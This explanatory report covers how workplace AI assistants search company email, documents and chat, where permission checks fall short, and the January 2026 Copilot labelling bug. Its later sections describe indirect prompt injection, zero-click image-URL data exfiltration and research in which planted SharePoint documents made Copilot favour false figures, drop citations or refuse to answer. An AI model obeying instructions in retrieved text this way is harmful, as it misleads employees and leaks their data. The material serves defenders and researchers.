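# Organization-wide search by AI assistants, and how far its results can be trusted

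## How organization-wide AI search works and what its permission checks leave open

Organization-wide search lets a workplace AI assistant answer a question by searching a company's email, chat, documents, wikis and support tickets at once. An employee types a question in ordinary language, the assistant searches every system the company has connected to it, and a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) writes one answer from the results, usually with citations. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Atlassian's Rovo all include this kind of search. Anthropic, which develops Claude, offers it as a shared project called "Ask Your Org", and the software company Glean sells an organization-wide search index.

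These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages and then gives them to the model to use in writing its answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to Facebook's AI research team, which introduced it in 2020 to address the plausible but false answers that models gave when their training data didn't cover a question. Questions about a company's internal work quickly reach that limit, because no public model has trained on documents such as last week's meeting notes.

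Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Glean all promise that their search gives an employee results only from items she could already open. These permission checks are a real protection and harder to build than they sound, but they control only who can read a passage. The passage may still be false or years out of date, and a stranger may have written it to steer the assistant.

### One question, from sign-in to answer

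Suppose an employee in the finance department of an invented company asks the assistant how to pay a supplier's latest invoice. Five items in the company's systems match her question:

- the policy page on supplier payments, in the company wiki
- a two-year-old draft of that policy, which nobody ever deleted from a shared drive
- a spreadsheet of suppliers' bank details, which only the finance department can open
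- an email from the supplier
- a support ticket in which a customer complains about a payment

An AI assistant reads, and sometimes writes to, workplace systems such as Slack or SharePoint through links called connectors. Before employees can use Ask Your Org, an owner of the company's account has to pick at least one connector for documents and one for chat (email is optional but recommended), according to Anthropic's *Use enterprise search*. Each employee then signs in to each system with her own credentials. For Microsoft 365, she signs in with Microsoft, and Claude's servers receive a token that lets them make requests in her name. Anthropic never receives her password. The token typically expires after 60 to 90 minutes and renews automatically. By default, she has to sign in again only after 90 days without use.

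The assistant next turns her question into searches. Anthropic maintains the instructions for Ask Your Org and also distributes a search plugin for the same job. Anthropic's *Enterprise Search* describes the plugin's first step as breaking a question into targeted searches for every connected source. A third-party copy of the plugin's instructions, skills.sh's *Search Strategy*, gives the details. The model first sorts the question into one of seven types, such as "decision", "status" or "factual". A question about how the company pays suppliers is factual, so the model looks first to the wiki and official documents and uses conversations for confirmation. It then writes separate queries for each system, using keywords where it knows a name (here, the supplier's) and searching by meaning where it doesn't know the exact wording. The queries run in parallel, so the search takes about as long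 as the slowest system takes to respond. If too little comes back, the model widens the search, first by dropping the date limit, which is one way a two-year-old draft can get into the results.

Retrieval itself works in one of two ways. With a live call, the connector hands the query to the source system at the time of the question and takes what that system returns. The alternative is an index, a searchable copy of the system's content, built in advance. Mu and colleagues describe the usual construction. Software cuts each document into chunks, and a second model (an embedding model) turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. At question time the same model turns the query into a vector *q*, and the system looks for the chunks *d* closest to it, often by cosine similarity:

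cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A slower model then re-orders the best candidates and keeps the top few. The formula doesn't use a chunk's author, so a passage that closely matches the question scores well whether the finance director or an outsider wrote it.

At some point in this process, a permission check tests whether the person asking may read an item in the system it comes from. With a live call, the source system runs the check, as it would if the employee searched there herself. An index needs its own copy of the rules. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* explains that every item in its index carries an access control list, a record of the people and groups who may read it, and that the search shows an item only to users with access in the source system. Our finance employee may read all five items. An engineer's results would leave out the spreadsheet, and he might never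 learn that it exists or that his answer is incomplete. The search interface in one of Anthropic's tools, for example, is designed to give the same error for a missing document and a forbidden one.

What survives gets a rank. The plugin's instructions give four factors, with weights that depend on the type of question. For a factual question the score is

0.3 × keyword match + 0.1 × freshness + 0.4 × source type + 0.2 × completeness

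The plugin calls the third factor "authority", meaning how official a type of source is. It ranks wiki pages highest, then shared documents, email announcements and finally chat messages. (Below, "authority" instead means a text's standing to direct the assistant.) Suppose, for illustration, that the policy page scores 0.6 for keywords, 0.3 for freshness, 1 for source type and 0.5 for completeness, which gives a weighted total of 0.71. The supplier's email, which arrived this morning and mentions the invoice by number, scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same factors, for a total of 0.76. The email ranks first even though the formula gives the most weight to how official a source is. The plugin is a set of written instructions to a model, not code, so the arithmetic is approximate at best.

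The software now assembles a prompt from the retrieved text (the passages that the search returned), the employee's question and the vendor's instructions, and the model uses it to write an answer. Anthropic's *Knowledge Synthesis*, a companion set of instructions, requires a source for every claim in the answer. It rates wiki pages highest and drafts low, and it tells the model to flag material older than a month as possibly outdated and to show disagreements between sources instead of silently choosing one. If the email gives a different bank account from the spreadsheet, an assistant that follows these rules should report the mismatch. But the model has to detect the mismatch first, and a citation shows only where a claim came from, so someone still has to open the source and judge it.

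Finally, the browser or app displays the answer, and in some products the assistant can then take actions. Microsoft describes Copilot Chat as read-only towards external systems unless a company adds connectors for actions. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector has many optional write tools that let the assistant send email, move files to the recycle bin, create inbox rules and post in Teams.

### An index or a live call

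The choice between the two designs decides how old the results can be, and also how old the permissions can be.

For some sources, Gemini Enterprise can either search the original live or search an indexed copy. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* explains that live search needs no storage, but its quality may be lower because nothing is indexed. An index takes more storage and time, and has to be updated as the original changes. A full sync replaces the whole copy and removes anything deleted from the original. An incremental sync, which runs every three hours by default, picks up only items that someone has added or changed. It skips deletions and identity data, the record of which users belong to which groups.

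Both omissions matter in the supplier example. If a colleague deletes the outdated draft, the three-hourly sync misses the deletion, and the draft stays in the index until the next full sync of documents, which an administrator can schedule as rarely as every seven days. Permissions can lag in the same way. Gemini Enterprise records separately which groups can read a page and which users belong to each group. If an employee leaves finance on Monday morning and an administrator removes her from the finance group straight away, she can no longer open the original spreadsheet. But the index still lists her as a member of the group until the next identity sync, which may come after half an hour or after a week, depending on the schedule. Until then, the permission check works correctly but uses the old list.

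Other index-based products have similar gaps. Microsoft tells administrators that incremental crawls of its indexed connectors don't remove deleted items or process permission changes, though parts of that guidance date from 2024 and the behaviour may have changed. Glean's *Connector refresh rates* lists shorter default schedules for many systems. For Google Drive, Glean rereads users, groups and memberships every hour and changed content every three hours, and Slack notifies it of many events as they happen. Even after a notification, Glean warns, a change doesn't appear in search immediately, because the software must still fetch and index the item. Anthropic has also offered an index, and its late-2025 help page, *Using Google Drive Cataloging on the Enterprise Plan*, warned that Claude might take several hours to register that a document had changed or gone.

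An index also depends on how it was first set up. Glean usually reads a source with a single administrator's credential and copies each document's permissions along with the document, according to its *Connector authentication requirements*. For GitHub and a few other sources, employees must also connect their own accounts before they see any results, so that Glean can match them to their identities there. In Gemini Enterprise, an administrator decides whether a data store has access control when creating it. Nobody can change the setting afterwards, according to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*, so the only way to correct a wrong choice is to create the data store again.

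Ask Your Org avoids most of this by keeping no index. It searches the source systems live through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, so its answers reflect the systems' current contents and permissions. Microsoft has added similar live connectors to Copilot, with general release from late April 2026, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a repost of Microsoft's notice. Live search depends on each system's own search function, however, which may be a substantial drawback. In *enterprise-search*, its instructions for AI agents that work with a Glean-style index, Anthropic recommends searching the index first because this "substantially reduces hallucinations" compared with querying each source separately, though it gives no figures. Neither design is simply better, and Anthropic itself recommends an index for one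 product while using none in Ask Your Org.

Nor does a live call get rid of every stored copy. Many companies let staff reach Microsoft 365 only from approved devices. In Anthropic's own tests, Microsoft's sign-in service judged Claude's requests by the device on record from the day the employee connected, not by the one in her hands. And the results of a live search stay in the chat where she asked for them. If she shares that chat, her colleagues can't see the retrieved passages, but they can see the answer that Claude wrote from them. A bank account number from the finance-only spreadsheet can reach someone outside finance in this way, with no fault in the permission check at all. The check ran when the assistant fetched the data, and nothing runs it again on the answer. (Some research systems attach labels that follow data through the assistant's later steps; ordinary access lists stay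 behind with the file.)

### What a permission check can and can't settle

Take the strictest case, a live call with perfectly current permissions. Before anyone relies on a passage that such a search returns, four separate things need an answer:

1. May this user read it?
2. Who could have written or changed it?
3. Is it true, and is it still current?
4. May it direct the assistant?

A permission check compares the identity of the person asking with the list of people who may read the item. Neither shows who wrote the item, whether it is accurate or what it is for, so even a well-built check can determine only whether the person may read it.

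Restricting who can read a source doesn't necessarily make a forged passage in it less likely. It roughly does for a finance-only spreadsheet, because mostly the same people can read and edit it. But a mailbox is among the most private places in a company to read from, and anyone in the world who has the address can put text into it. Support tickets are similar. To judge the risk of forgery, one needs the passage's provenance, the record of where it came from and who could have written or changed it, which an access list for readers doesn't contain. According to the instructions in *enterprise-search*, results contain only what the signed-in identity may see, but the agent must still treat them as untrusted because anyone with write access to the source system may have written them.

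Checking whether a document is true and current is harder still, because no database field records this. Search tools instead rely on the date of the last change, the type of source, and whether sources agree. These signals help with an outdated draft if someone labelled it a draft. They help less with a wiki page whose owner has left the company and whose payment rules are old, if a colleague fixed a typo last week and so gave the page a recent date.

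The last item on the list is authority, meaning a text's standing to direct the assistant, as distinct from its being readable or true. A trust boundary separates text whose instructions the assistant may follow from text it may use only as information. The vendor's instructions and the employee's question belong in the first group. Retrieved text belongs in the second, and developers have published rules to that effect. This applies even to a policy page made up mostly of instructions, such as "get two approvals" and "pay within thirty days", because those instructions are addressed to the company's staff. The assistant should report that payments need two approvals, but it shouldn't seek those approvals merely because it retrieved the instruction from the wiki.

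Here are the five results of the finance employee's search, with an answer to each question.

| Search result | May she read it? | Who could have written it? | Is it true and current? | May it direct the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page in the wiki | Yes | The finance team, and anyone else with edit rights in that part of the wiki | Probably; the date of the last proper review matters more than the last edit | No. It tells her what the rules are |
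| Outdated draft | Yes, like everyone with access to the shared drive | Its author, and anyone who could edit the file since | No. The approval limits have changed | No |
| Finance-only spreadsheet | Yes, because she works in finance | Finance staff, though they may have copied details from suppliers' emails | Probably, if someone confirmed the latest changes | No |
| Supplier's email | Yes, it's in her mailbox | The supplier, someone who has broken into the supplier's account, or an imitator | Unknown. She should confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file | No |
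| Customer's ticket | Yes, all staff can read tickets | Anyone who can fill in the support form | Unknown, and it concerns a different payment | No |

The column about reading rights has the same entry in every row because the search has already removed every passage that would get a "no", so the model can't use permission to tell the remaining passages apart. The differences that matter for paying the right account are all in the two columns that the check doesn't cover. The last column also has the same entry in every row, but that entry is a rule that no permission check enforces, and whether it is followed depends on the model's behavior.

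### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that the assistant acts for the attacker instead of its user. It's called indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant. For example, a customer could file a support ticket and add, below the complaint, instructions for any AI system that reads it. The assistant would read them only when an employee asked a harmless question and the search happened to retrieve the ticket.

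Mu and colleagues distinguish these attacks from data poisoning, in which someone plants false text so that the system gives a wrong answer. They say poisoning works only if the planted text resembles the question closely enough for the search to return it, and then outweighs what the model would otherwise have said. An injected instruction must meet much the same conditions, but it changes what the assistant does rather than what the employee believes, and it may leave the visible answer looking normal.

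A language model can follow an instruction in a customer's ticket because it receives the vendor's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it produces its output from the whole sequence. A conventional program keeps its commands and data apart. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, calls this mixing of instructions and data its "original sin". He compares it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the program runs it. Database programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text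 as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for instructions.

Willison goes further and says models cannot consider where their tokens came from, which is probably too strong. Developers mark retrieved text and train models to treat it differently, and a model can often correctly report which passage came from an email. But the marks are part of the same token sequence as the text, and training makes the model likely to treat that text differently without the guarantee a database offers. An attacker can therefore try many wordings until one works.

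A successful injection is serious because the assistant acts with somebody else's rights. In computer security, a program misled into using its own rights for someone who doesn't have them has long been called a confused deputy. The customer who filed the ticket can't open the finance-only spreadsheet, but the assistant can because it is working for an employee in finance. If text in the ticket leads the assistant to reveal the bank details, every permission check passes, because the employee is allowed to read both the ticket and the spreadsheet, and the requests for both carry her valid token.

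Signing in each user separately, as Ask Your Org does, therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack. A misled assistant can still reach everything that one employee can, and a finance director can reach a great deal. Tenable, a security company, explains that Anthropic's Claude Tag instead has its own identity in shared Slack channels, with permissions that an administrator sets once and everyone who tags it uses. Those permissions may exceed the asker's, so even a question asked in good faith can draw on data that the asker couldn't open, unless the administrator has limited Claude Tag to what the whole channel may see.

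### How data gets out

Willison argues that an outsider can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same security failure wherever it occurs. His argument is based on how these systems are built, not on measured attack rates. Filters and better training can make an attack fail most of the time even when all three conditions hold.

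The argument is most useful for showing what a defender can change. Organization-wide search meets two of the conditions by design, because it reads private data and, once it covers email or support tickets, text from strangers. A company could leave those sources out, but then the assistant couldn't find a supplier's invoice. Defenders must therefore rely largely on restricting the third condition, the outward channel, which is any means by which an assistant's output or action can carry data to an outsider.

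Closing every outward channel still wouldn't make the search safe, because the three conditions describe only data theft. If the assistant repeats a forged email's claim that a supplier has a new bank account, and an employee pays into it, the company loses money without any data leaving. An injected instruction that makes the assistant delete files also does harm without sending data out.

An assistant can leak data through an email it sends or, less obviously, through the display of its answer. Assistants write their answers with light formatting marks, which the browser turns into headings, links and pictures. For a picture, the answer contains only an address, and the browser fetches the picture from there as soon as the answer appears. The browser's request includes the full address, which can contain extra text. So if an injected instruction gets the model to write an image address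 that points to an outsider's server and contains an account number, the browser sends the number to that server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual. A link can carry data in the same way, but the employee has to click it, which makes the attack one-click.

The standard defence against the image route is a Content Security Policy. The assistant's website sends the browser the page along with a list of permitted sources for pictures, scripts and other material, and the browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere. This is much better protection than asking the model to be careful, because the browser blocks the picture even if an injected instruction succeeds completely.

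However, the list of permitted domains can be too broad. Vendors permit their own domains, sometimes whole families of them, so that pictures from their services appear. If any server in those domains forwards requests to other addresses, the restriction can be bypassed. Willison reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot had this weakness. A Content Security Policy also mainly governs what a page loads by itself, so it generally doesn't stop an employee from following a link to another site.

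It doesn't affect what a connector sends, because those requests leave from the vendor's servers and never pass through the browser. The defence there is to limit the tools. Emails that Claude sends through its Microsoft 365 connector can't have attachments, and they carry a header that identifies them as an agent's work. By default Claude asks the employee before it sends a message, but since November 9, 2026, administrators in most organizations on Anthropic's business plans can set the sending tools to "Always allow", after which an employee can let Claude send without asking her each time. In "Automatically approve" mode, an automated check looks for risky actions instead, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss them.

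## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails of January 2026

For several weeks in early 2026, a programming error let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarize emails that companies had labelled confidential. The companies had set a policy to keep anything with that label out of Copilot's answers. No attacker was involved, and nothing suggests that a permission check failed.

### From the first reports to the fix

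Customers first reported the fault on January 21, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an article by Office 365 IT Pros, the team behind a long-running handbook for Microsoft 365 administrators. On February 3 Microsoft opened service advisory CW1226324. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* suggests that this bland description may be why the fault went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

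*Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quotes a plainer notice. In it, Microsoft admitted that Copilot was summarizing messages labelled confidential even where a customer had configured a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that stops people or software from using certain data in certain ways. The error let through labelled mail in Sent Items and Drafts, but doesn't appear to have affected other folders. Because confidential messages often end up in Sent Items, checking that folder looks like an easy test to run before release, as Office 365 IT Pros points out.

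Microsoft found the error and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem, but the patch took weeks to reach everyone. On February 19 Microsoft was still waiting for it to reach the remaining environments. TechInformed reports that it had reached most of them a day later. Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed a "configuration update" to enterprise customers worldwide.

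As of February 20, Microsoft had not disclosed when the defect began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed. It dated the issue to January 21, but that may be the day of the first complaints. Office 365 IT Pros asked for a post-incident report to establish whether the error had always existed or was introduced by a later change. Microsoft had scheduled the general release of the feature that excludes emails from Copilot by label for August 2025, so Copilot may have been using barred emails for about four weeks or for about half a year. Only customers who had set a policy to exclude emails this way could be affected.

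### How a label should keep an email out of an answer

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a file or an email. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares it to a stamp that stays with the item wherever it is saved. An administrator can make a label encrypt the item or add a watermark, but some labels only classify it. A "Confidential" label that only classifies an email doesn't keep it out of Copilot unless an administrator also writes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that bars Copilot from processing items with that label.

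Suppose the finance employee from the earlier example emails the company's lawyers about a dispute with the supplier and labels the email "Confidential". A week later, she asks Copilot for everything on that supplier.

1. The search finds her email among the matches.
2. The permission check tests whether she may open it. She may, because she wrote it.
3. The DLP rule compares the email's label with the labels that the company has barred. "Confidential" is one of them, so Copilot may not extract the email's content.
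4. The model writes an answer from the remaining items. The answer may still list the email as a source, with a link.

Microsoft documents that the user must first have permission and that the exclusion then applies as a further restriction. The detail about extraction comes from Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, in which Tony Redmond, lead author of the same administrators' handbook, examined an early version of the feature. The January error affected the third step.

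The permission check depends on who is asking. The DLP rule checks an item against a list of labels and gives the same result for every user it covers, including the item's author. If the permission check fails, someone without access may see the email, whereas if the DLP rule fails, someone with access gets an AI summary of an email that the company wanted no AI system to process.

After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros tested the exclusion with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content. So even a working exclusion confirms that the email exists. This is more open than the permission check, which removes items without telling the user. Since July 2026, users have seen a standard message when a DLP policy restricts content, according to Microsoft (2026), so they can tell that an answer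 may be incomplete.

Encryption would not have helped much with these folders. Copilot can return the content of an encrypted item only if the user holds a right called EXTRACT, which also lets her copy text from the item. A company can let a colleague view a document without granting him EXTRACT, and Copilot then gives him a link instead of a summary. But Microsoft notes that whoever applies the encryption always holds EXTRACT, so encryption does not stop Copilot from returning content to the user who encrypted it. For mail that a user had written and encrypted herself, the DLP policy was therefore probably the only barrier.

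### Where labelled content stays available

The DLP policy has gaps even when it works as designed. According to Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026, it covers only emails sent since January 1, 2025, and doesn't cover calendar invitations or the contents of files that a user uploads with a question. It also covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document stores. *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice, describes an extension to files stored anywhere. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

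According to Microsoft, Copilot doesn't recognize labels on Teams chats or on data that arrives through connectors from outside systems. A label on a whole SharePoint site or team doesn't pass to the items inside it, so a message in a team labelled "Confidential" carries no label when Copilot summarizes it. Another assistant, Channel Agent, answers questions inside a Teams channel, and administrators can't use DLP to stop it summarizing labelled files. It checks the access rights of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it may summarize a document for colleagues who can't open it. It warns the person asking about this.

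Microsoft's documentation says that when certain Office apps exclude labelled files from Copilot, "the content remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", such as Teams and Copilot Chat. This sentence concerns a label setting that stops Office apps from sending a file's content to Microsoft's online services for analysis. It caused confusion during the January case, and Willing cites it as if it described the email fault, which was a separate matter. When Redmond tried the setting for Practical 365, Copilot's chat still found and listed the protected documents but couldn't summarize them. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would extend the setting to every connected feature that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Copilot can still find the files, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

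### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. This is probably true, because the emails were in the user's own mailbox and Copilot searches with that user's rights. An engineer couldn't have used the fault to read the finance director's mail. England's National Health Service, whose support site listed the issue, told BBC News that the drafts and sent emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to GMX. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot also read incoming messages within the sent threads. That seems plausible, since replies usually quote the message they answer, but the user already had access to those messages.

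Microsoft's reply addresses who could see the emails, but the customers' policies governed what Copilot could process. For this reason, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's point technically true but beside the point. For example, a law firm that has promised to keep a client's papers away from AI systems breaks that promise as soon as Copilot processes an email in that client's file, even if only the lawyer who wrote the email reads the summary.

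A summary is also a new copy of the information. Microsoft directs compliance staff to eDiscovery, its tool for legal searches, for the text of users' questions and Copilot's answers, so a summary of a confidential email can turn up there unexpectedly. The user may paste it into a report for other people. There is good reason to exclude the most sensitive mail even from its author's Copilot searches, because instructions that an outsider plants in another message can't make the model reveal an email it never receives.

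Microsoft added that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The claim about access controls fits the evidence. The data protection policies were intact only in the sense that customers' settings were still in place, because Copilot wasn't applying them to two folders. Microsoft conceded in the same statement that Copilot should have excluded this content. No one has shown that the fault did much harm between colleagues. But a customer with a legal or contractual duty to keep certain mail away from AI can't tell from Microsoft's assurance whether it met that duty, and may struggle to find out without a count of the emails processed.

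### Oversharing

In the January case, a safeguard failed. A more ordinary problem is oversharing, where the safeguards work but the permissions let many people open a file that only a few should see. This usually happens through neglect, such as when someone shares a site with the whole company, creates a public link, or adds a group whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

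John's article starts from a comedy sketch. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the first quarter, and it finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February. The sketch is fiction, but the mechanism it shows is accurate. Brenda could have opened that file before the company bought Copilot, but she didn't know it existed.

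Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that the designers of permission systems assumed that enough friction would deter curious people. For example, if Brenda could open 40,000 company files and spent ten seconds on each, she would need about 111 hours to look through them all. An assistant can find the restructuring plan with one query. Ordinary company search engines had already removed some of this friction. An employee who typed "restructuring" into one might have found the same file, but she had to suspect something first. An assistant that searches by meaning can return the file in answer to an innocent question about goals.

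It is much less clear how often this happens. Bargury says Zenity has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who shouldn't have had access. He gives no number, and Zenity benefits from the worry because it sells software to monitor AI agents. The nearest figure in John's article comes from Microsoft, another vendor, which says more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. That figure measures the adoption of agents, not how many files are open to the wrong people.

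A useful measurement would take a random sample of employees, count the sensitive files each can open, and ask the files' owners which of those employees need them. Asking the owners matters most, because a sensitive file can rightly be open to hundreds of people. A vendor's scan that skips this step will count some proper sharing as exposure and overstate the problem.

### Harmless items that add up

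Even a company with perfect permissions has to deal with aggregation, in which several items that are harmless alone combine into a sensitive answer. Suppose an employee in the invented company's Denver office asks the assistant what she should know before planning next year's work. It finds four items that all staff may read:

- a facilities ticket about ending the office's cleaning contract in June
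- a travel budget with no trips to Denver after May
- a purchase order for 34 places on a course for people seeking new jobs
- the staff directory, which lists 34 people in Denver

The assistant answers that the company appears to be closing the Denver office in June and dismissing everyone there. Nobody made a mistake with any of the four items. They all pass the permission check, and because each is labeled "General", a DLP policy for confidential material matches none of them.

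The label on the answer doesn't help either. When Copilot Chat draws on several items, it shows the user the label with the highest priority among them, which is typically the most restrictive. Files that Copilot generates have followed the same rule since July 2026, according to Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*. For sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then,

label(answer) = max(label(*s*₁), …, label(*s*ₙ))

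and the maximum of four "General" labels is "General". Kusenberg, a consultant on Microsoft's compliance tools, calls this "classification by provenance, not a fresh judgement of the content". The rule works well when one source is secret, because the secret source raises the label of the whole answer. It can't register a secret that appears only when someone puts the sources together.

The answer may also be wrong. Perhaps the company is moving the Denver team to a larger building in June, and the course is for seasonal workers at a warehouse. The employee could open all four sources and find exactly what the assistant cited, but no statement that the office will close. The assistant inferred the closure, and checking the citations one by one won't test that inference.

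### What administrators can do, and what it costs

Administrators can correct the permissions, or leave them unchanged and limit what the assistant may search or use. The main options for Microsoft 365 differ considerably in the access they still allow.

| Measure | Effect | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission review | Removes unneeded access for people and assistants alike | Aggregation of items that staff may rightly read | Takes owners' time, again and again; some people lose access they needed |
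| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot | Sensitive files stored elsewhere; people can still open overshared files | Staff who rightly use the site can't ask Copilot about it |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits site search to 100 chosen sites | Overshared files within those sites | Ordinary search shrinks for everyone too |
| DLP policy based on labels | Keeps the content of labelled items out of answers | Unlabelled items, file names and the gaps described above | Copilot stops working in the labelled files, even for their authors |
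| Permissions set by the author of each file | Encrypt the file so that only chosen readers can open it, and keep its content out of the index | File names | Authors must choose the readers every time |

Permission reviews and author-set permissions also stop an employee from opening an overshared file by hand, which the other measures don't. Author-set permissions protect only the files whose authors set them, so the review probably deserves the most effort. But it's slow, and a reviewer checking items one at a time would have no obvious reason to restrict the Denver purchase order. Narrowing the search reduces aggregation because the assistant has fewer pieces to combine, but it also removes much of what the company bought the assistant for. A limit of 100 sites may be tolerable for a few months while administrators clean up permissions, but much harder to accept permanently.

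Office 365 IT Pros recommends keeping critical information in sites that Copilot can't search, but admits that sensitive information isn't always collected in one place. Labels can protect scattered files if somebody applies them. A company can force employees to label everything they save, but Microsoft warns that people without training may choose inaccurate labels, and that labelling becomes noticeably less effective with more than five main labels. Microsoft also plans a control that would exclude unlabelled sensitive files and emails from its Cowork assistant's answers, with release estimated for January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). The control would only exclude items that software had already classified as sensitive.

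The separate label setting for Office apps also has the side effect of turning off suggested replies, text predictions and some of Outlook's warnings about sensitive data for the protected content. In an example from Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services*, Outlook no longer warned the sender about credit card details in a message, though Microsoft's servers could still block it.

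Labels have never protected file names. A label and a DLP policy would have kept the contents of Brenda's restructuring file out of Copilot's answer, but Copilot could still have listed the file by name, and the name alone reveals most of the secret. In Practical 365, Redmond recommends leaving revealing keywords out of the titles of sensitive documents, but colleagues who legitimately need those documents will then have trouble finding them.

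## Shared documents: false answers and the GeminiJack flaw

The emails that Copilot wrongly summarized in January 2026 were genuine, but an assistant can also retrieve text that somebody wrote to mislead employees or redirect the assistant. A company's own document store is a convenient place to put such text. The company's exposure depends largely on who can write to the sources its assistant searches. That group may be larger than the company realizes, because access reviews mostly cover who can read a file.

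### Who can write to the searched sources

The table lists common routes for text to get into a company's search results. Settings differ between companies, and an administrator can block some of these routes.

| Source | Who can put text there | Why the text may look internal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Employees, guests with editing rights, and outsiders whose files an employee saves | The file is in a company folder under a colleague's name |
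| Documents shared from outside | Often anyone with an account on the same document service | Search results list them next to the company's own files |
| Public chat channels | Every employee, and sometimes guests such as contractors | The message is in the company's workspace |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an employee an invitation | The event appears among her own meetings |
| Support tickets | Any customer | The ticket has the company's layout and reference number |

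A file's location shows that somebody with access put it there, but not who wrote the text. Suppose the finance employee's search returns a file called "New supplier bank details" from the finance folder, with a colleague listed as the owner. The colleague may have saved it from an email that he wrongly believed came from the supplier. The folder, the owner's name and the access list would then all be correct, even though the bank account belongs to a stranger. Document systems generally record who edited a file, but they can't determine where that person copied a paragraph from.

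A similar attack may work on Slack. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a post by PromptArmor, a company that assesses AI risks in other vendors' software, describes an employee who downloads a PDF with hidden instructions and uploads it to a channel. The outsider who wrote the PDF doesn't need a Slack account. PromptArmor thought this attack was very likely to work but hadn't tested it.

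Employees can also plant text themselves. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConfusedPilot* that vendors of these assistants have concentrated on attackers outside the company. An employee can change what the assistant tells her director by saving a document of her own where the director's searches will find it, without breaking into anyone's files.

### False content that needs no instruction

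RoyChowdhury and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 on documents in SharePoint. They illustrate their attacks with an invented clothing company. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a genuine report that fleece jacket sales have risen in three areas and that the company will expand. Eve, who works under her, saves a false report that sales have fallen in all three and that the company will close its operations there. Bob, the sales director, can open both reports and asks Copilot about fleece jackets.

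On its own, the false report failed, because Copilot presented both versions with a link to each. The researchers reasonably assume that Bob would become suspicious and that somebody would then question Eve's document. Anthropic's instructions for its search plugin also call for this handling of conflicting sources. Showing both versions isn't complete protection, since Copilot gave Eve's version first and a busy director might not read on.

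Copilot gave only Eve's figures once she added an instruction that her report should take precedence. Another instruction made it leave out the citation as well. When she added text marking her report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer, so Bob couldn't get Alice's figures from it either. These are all indirect prompt injections, and they worked even though Eve had no rights over anyone else's documents.

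RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly the attacks took effect. They filled SharePoint with 100 to 500 genuine documents, added false ones amounting to 1% or 10% of that number, and repeated a question until the answer changed. The instruction to prefer the false report took effect after 74 seconds with 100 genuine documents and one false one, and after 406 seconds with 500 genuine and 50 false. The paper gives no success rates, so it shows that the attacks could work against the Copilot of 2024, but not how often. Microsoft has changed the product considerably since then.

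The researchers also measured how long Copilot kept using deleted content. It used a false report for about 42 seconds after they deleted the file, and for about 74 seconds if they removed only the text. For genuine documents, the delays were about 164 and 183 seconds. These delays are short compared with the days that some index schedules allow, but long enough for an attacker to delete the evidence before anyone looks for it. Bob would get an answer with a link to a page that no longer exists.

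Bob might also save the answer in a planning memo. The false figures would then be in a document with an honest author, and deleting Eve's report wouldn't remove them. A later search could return the memo to other directors, who would have no obvious reason to doubt it.
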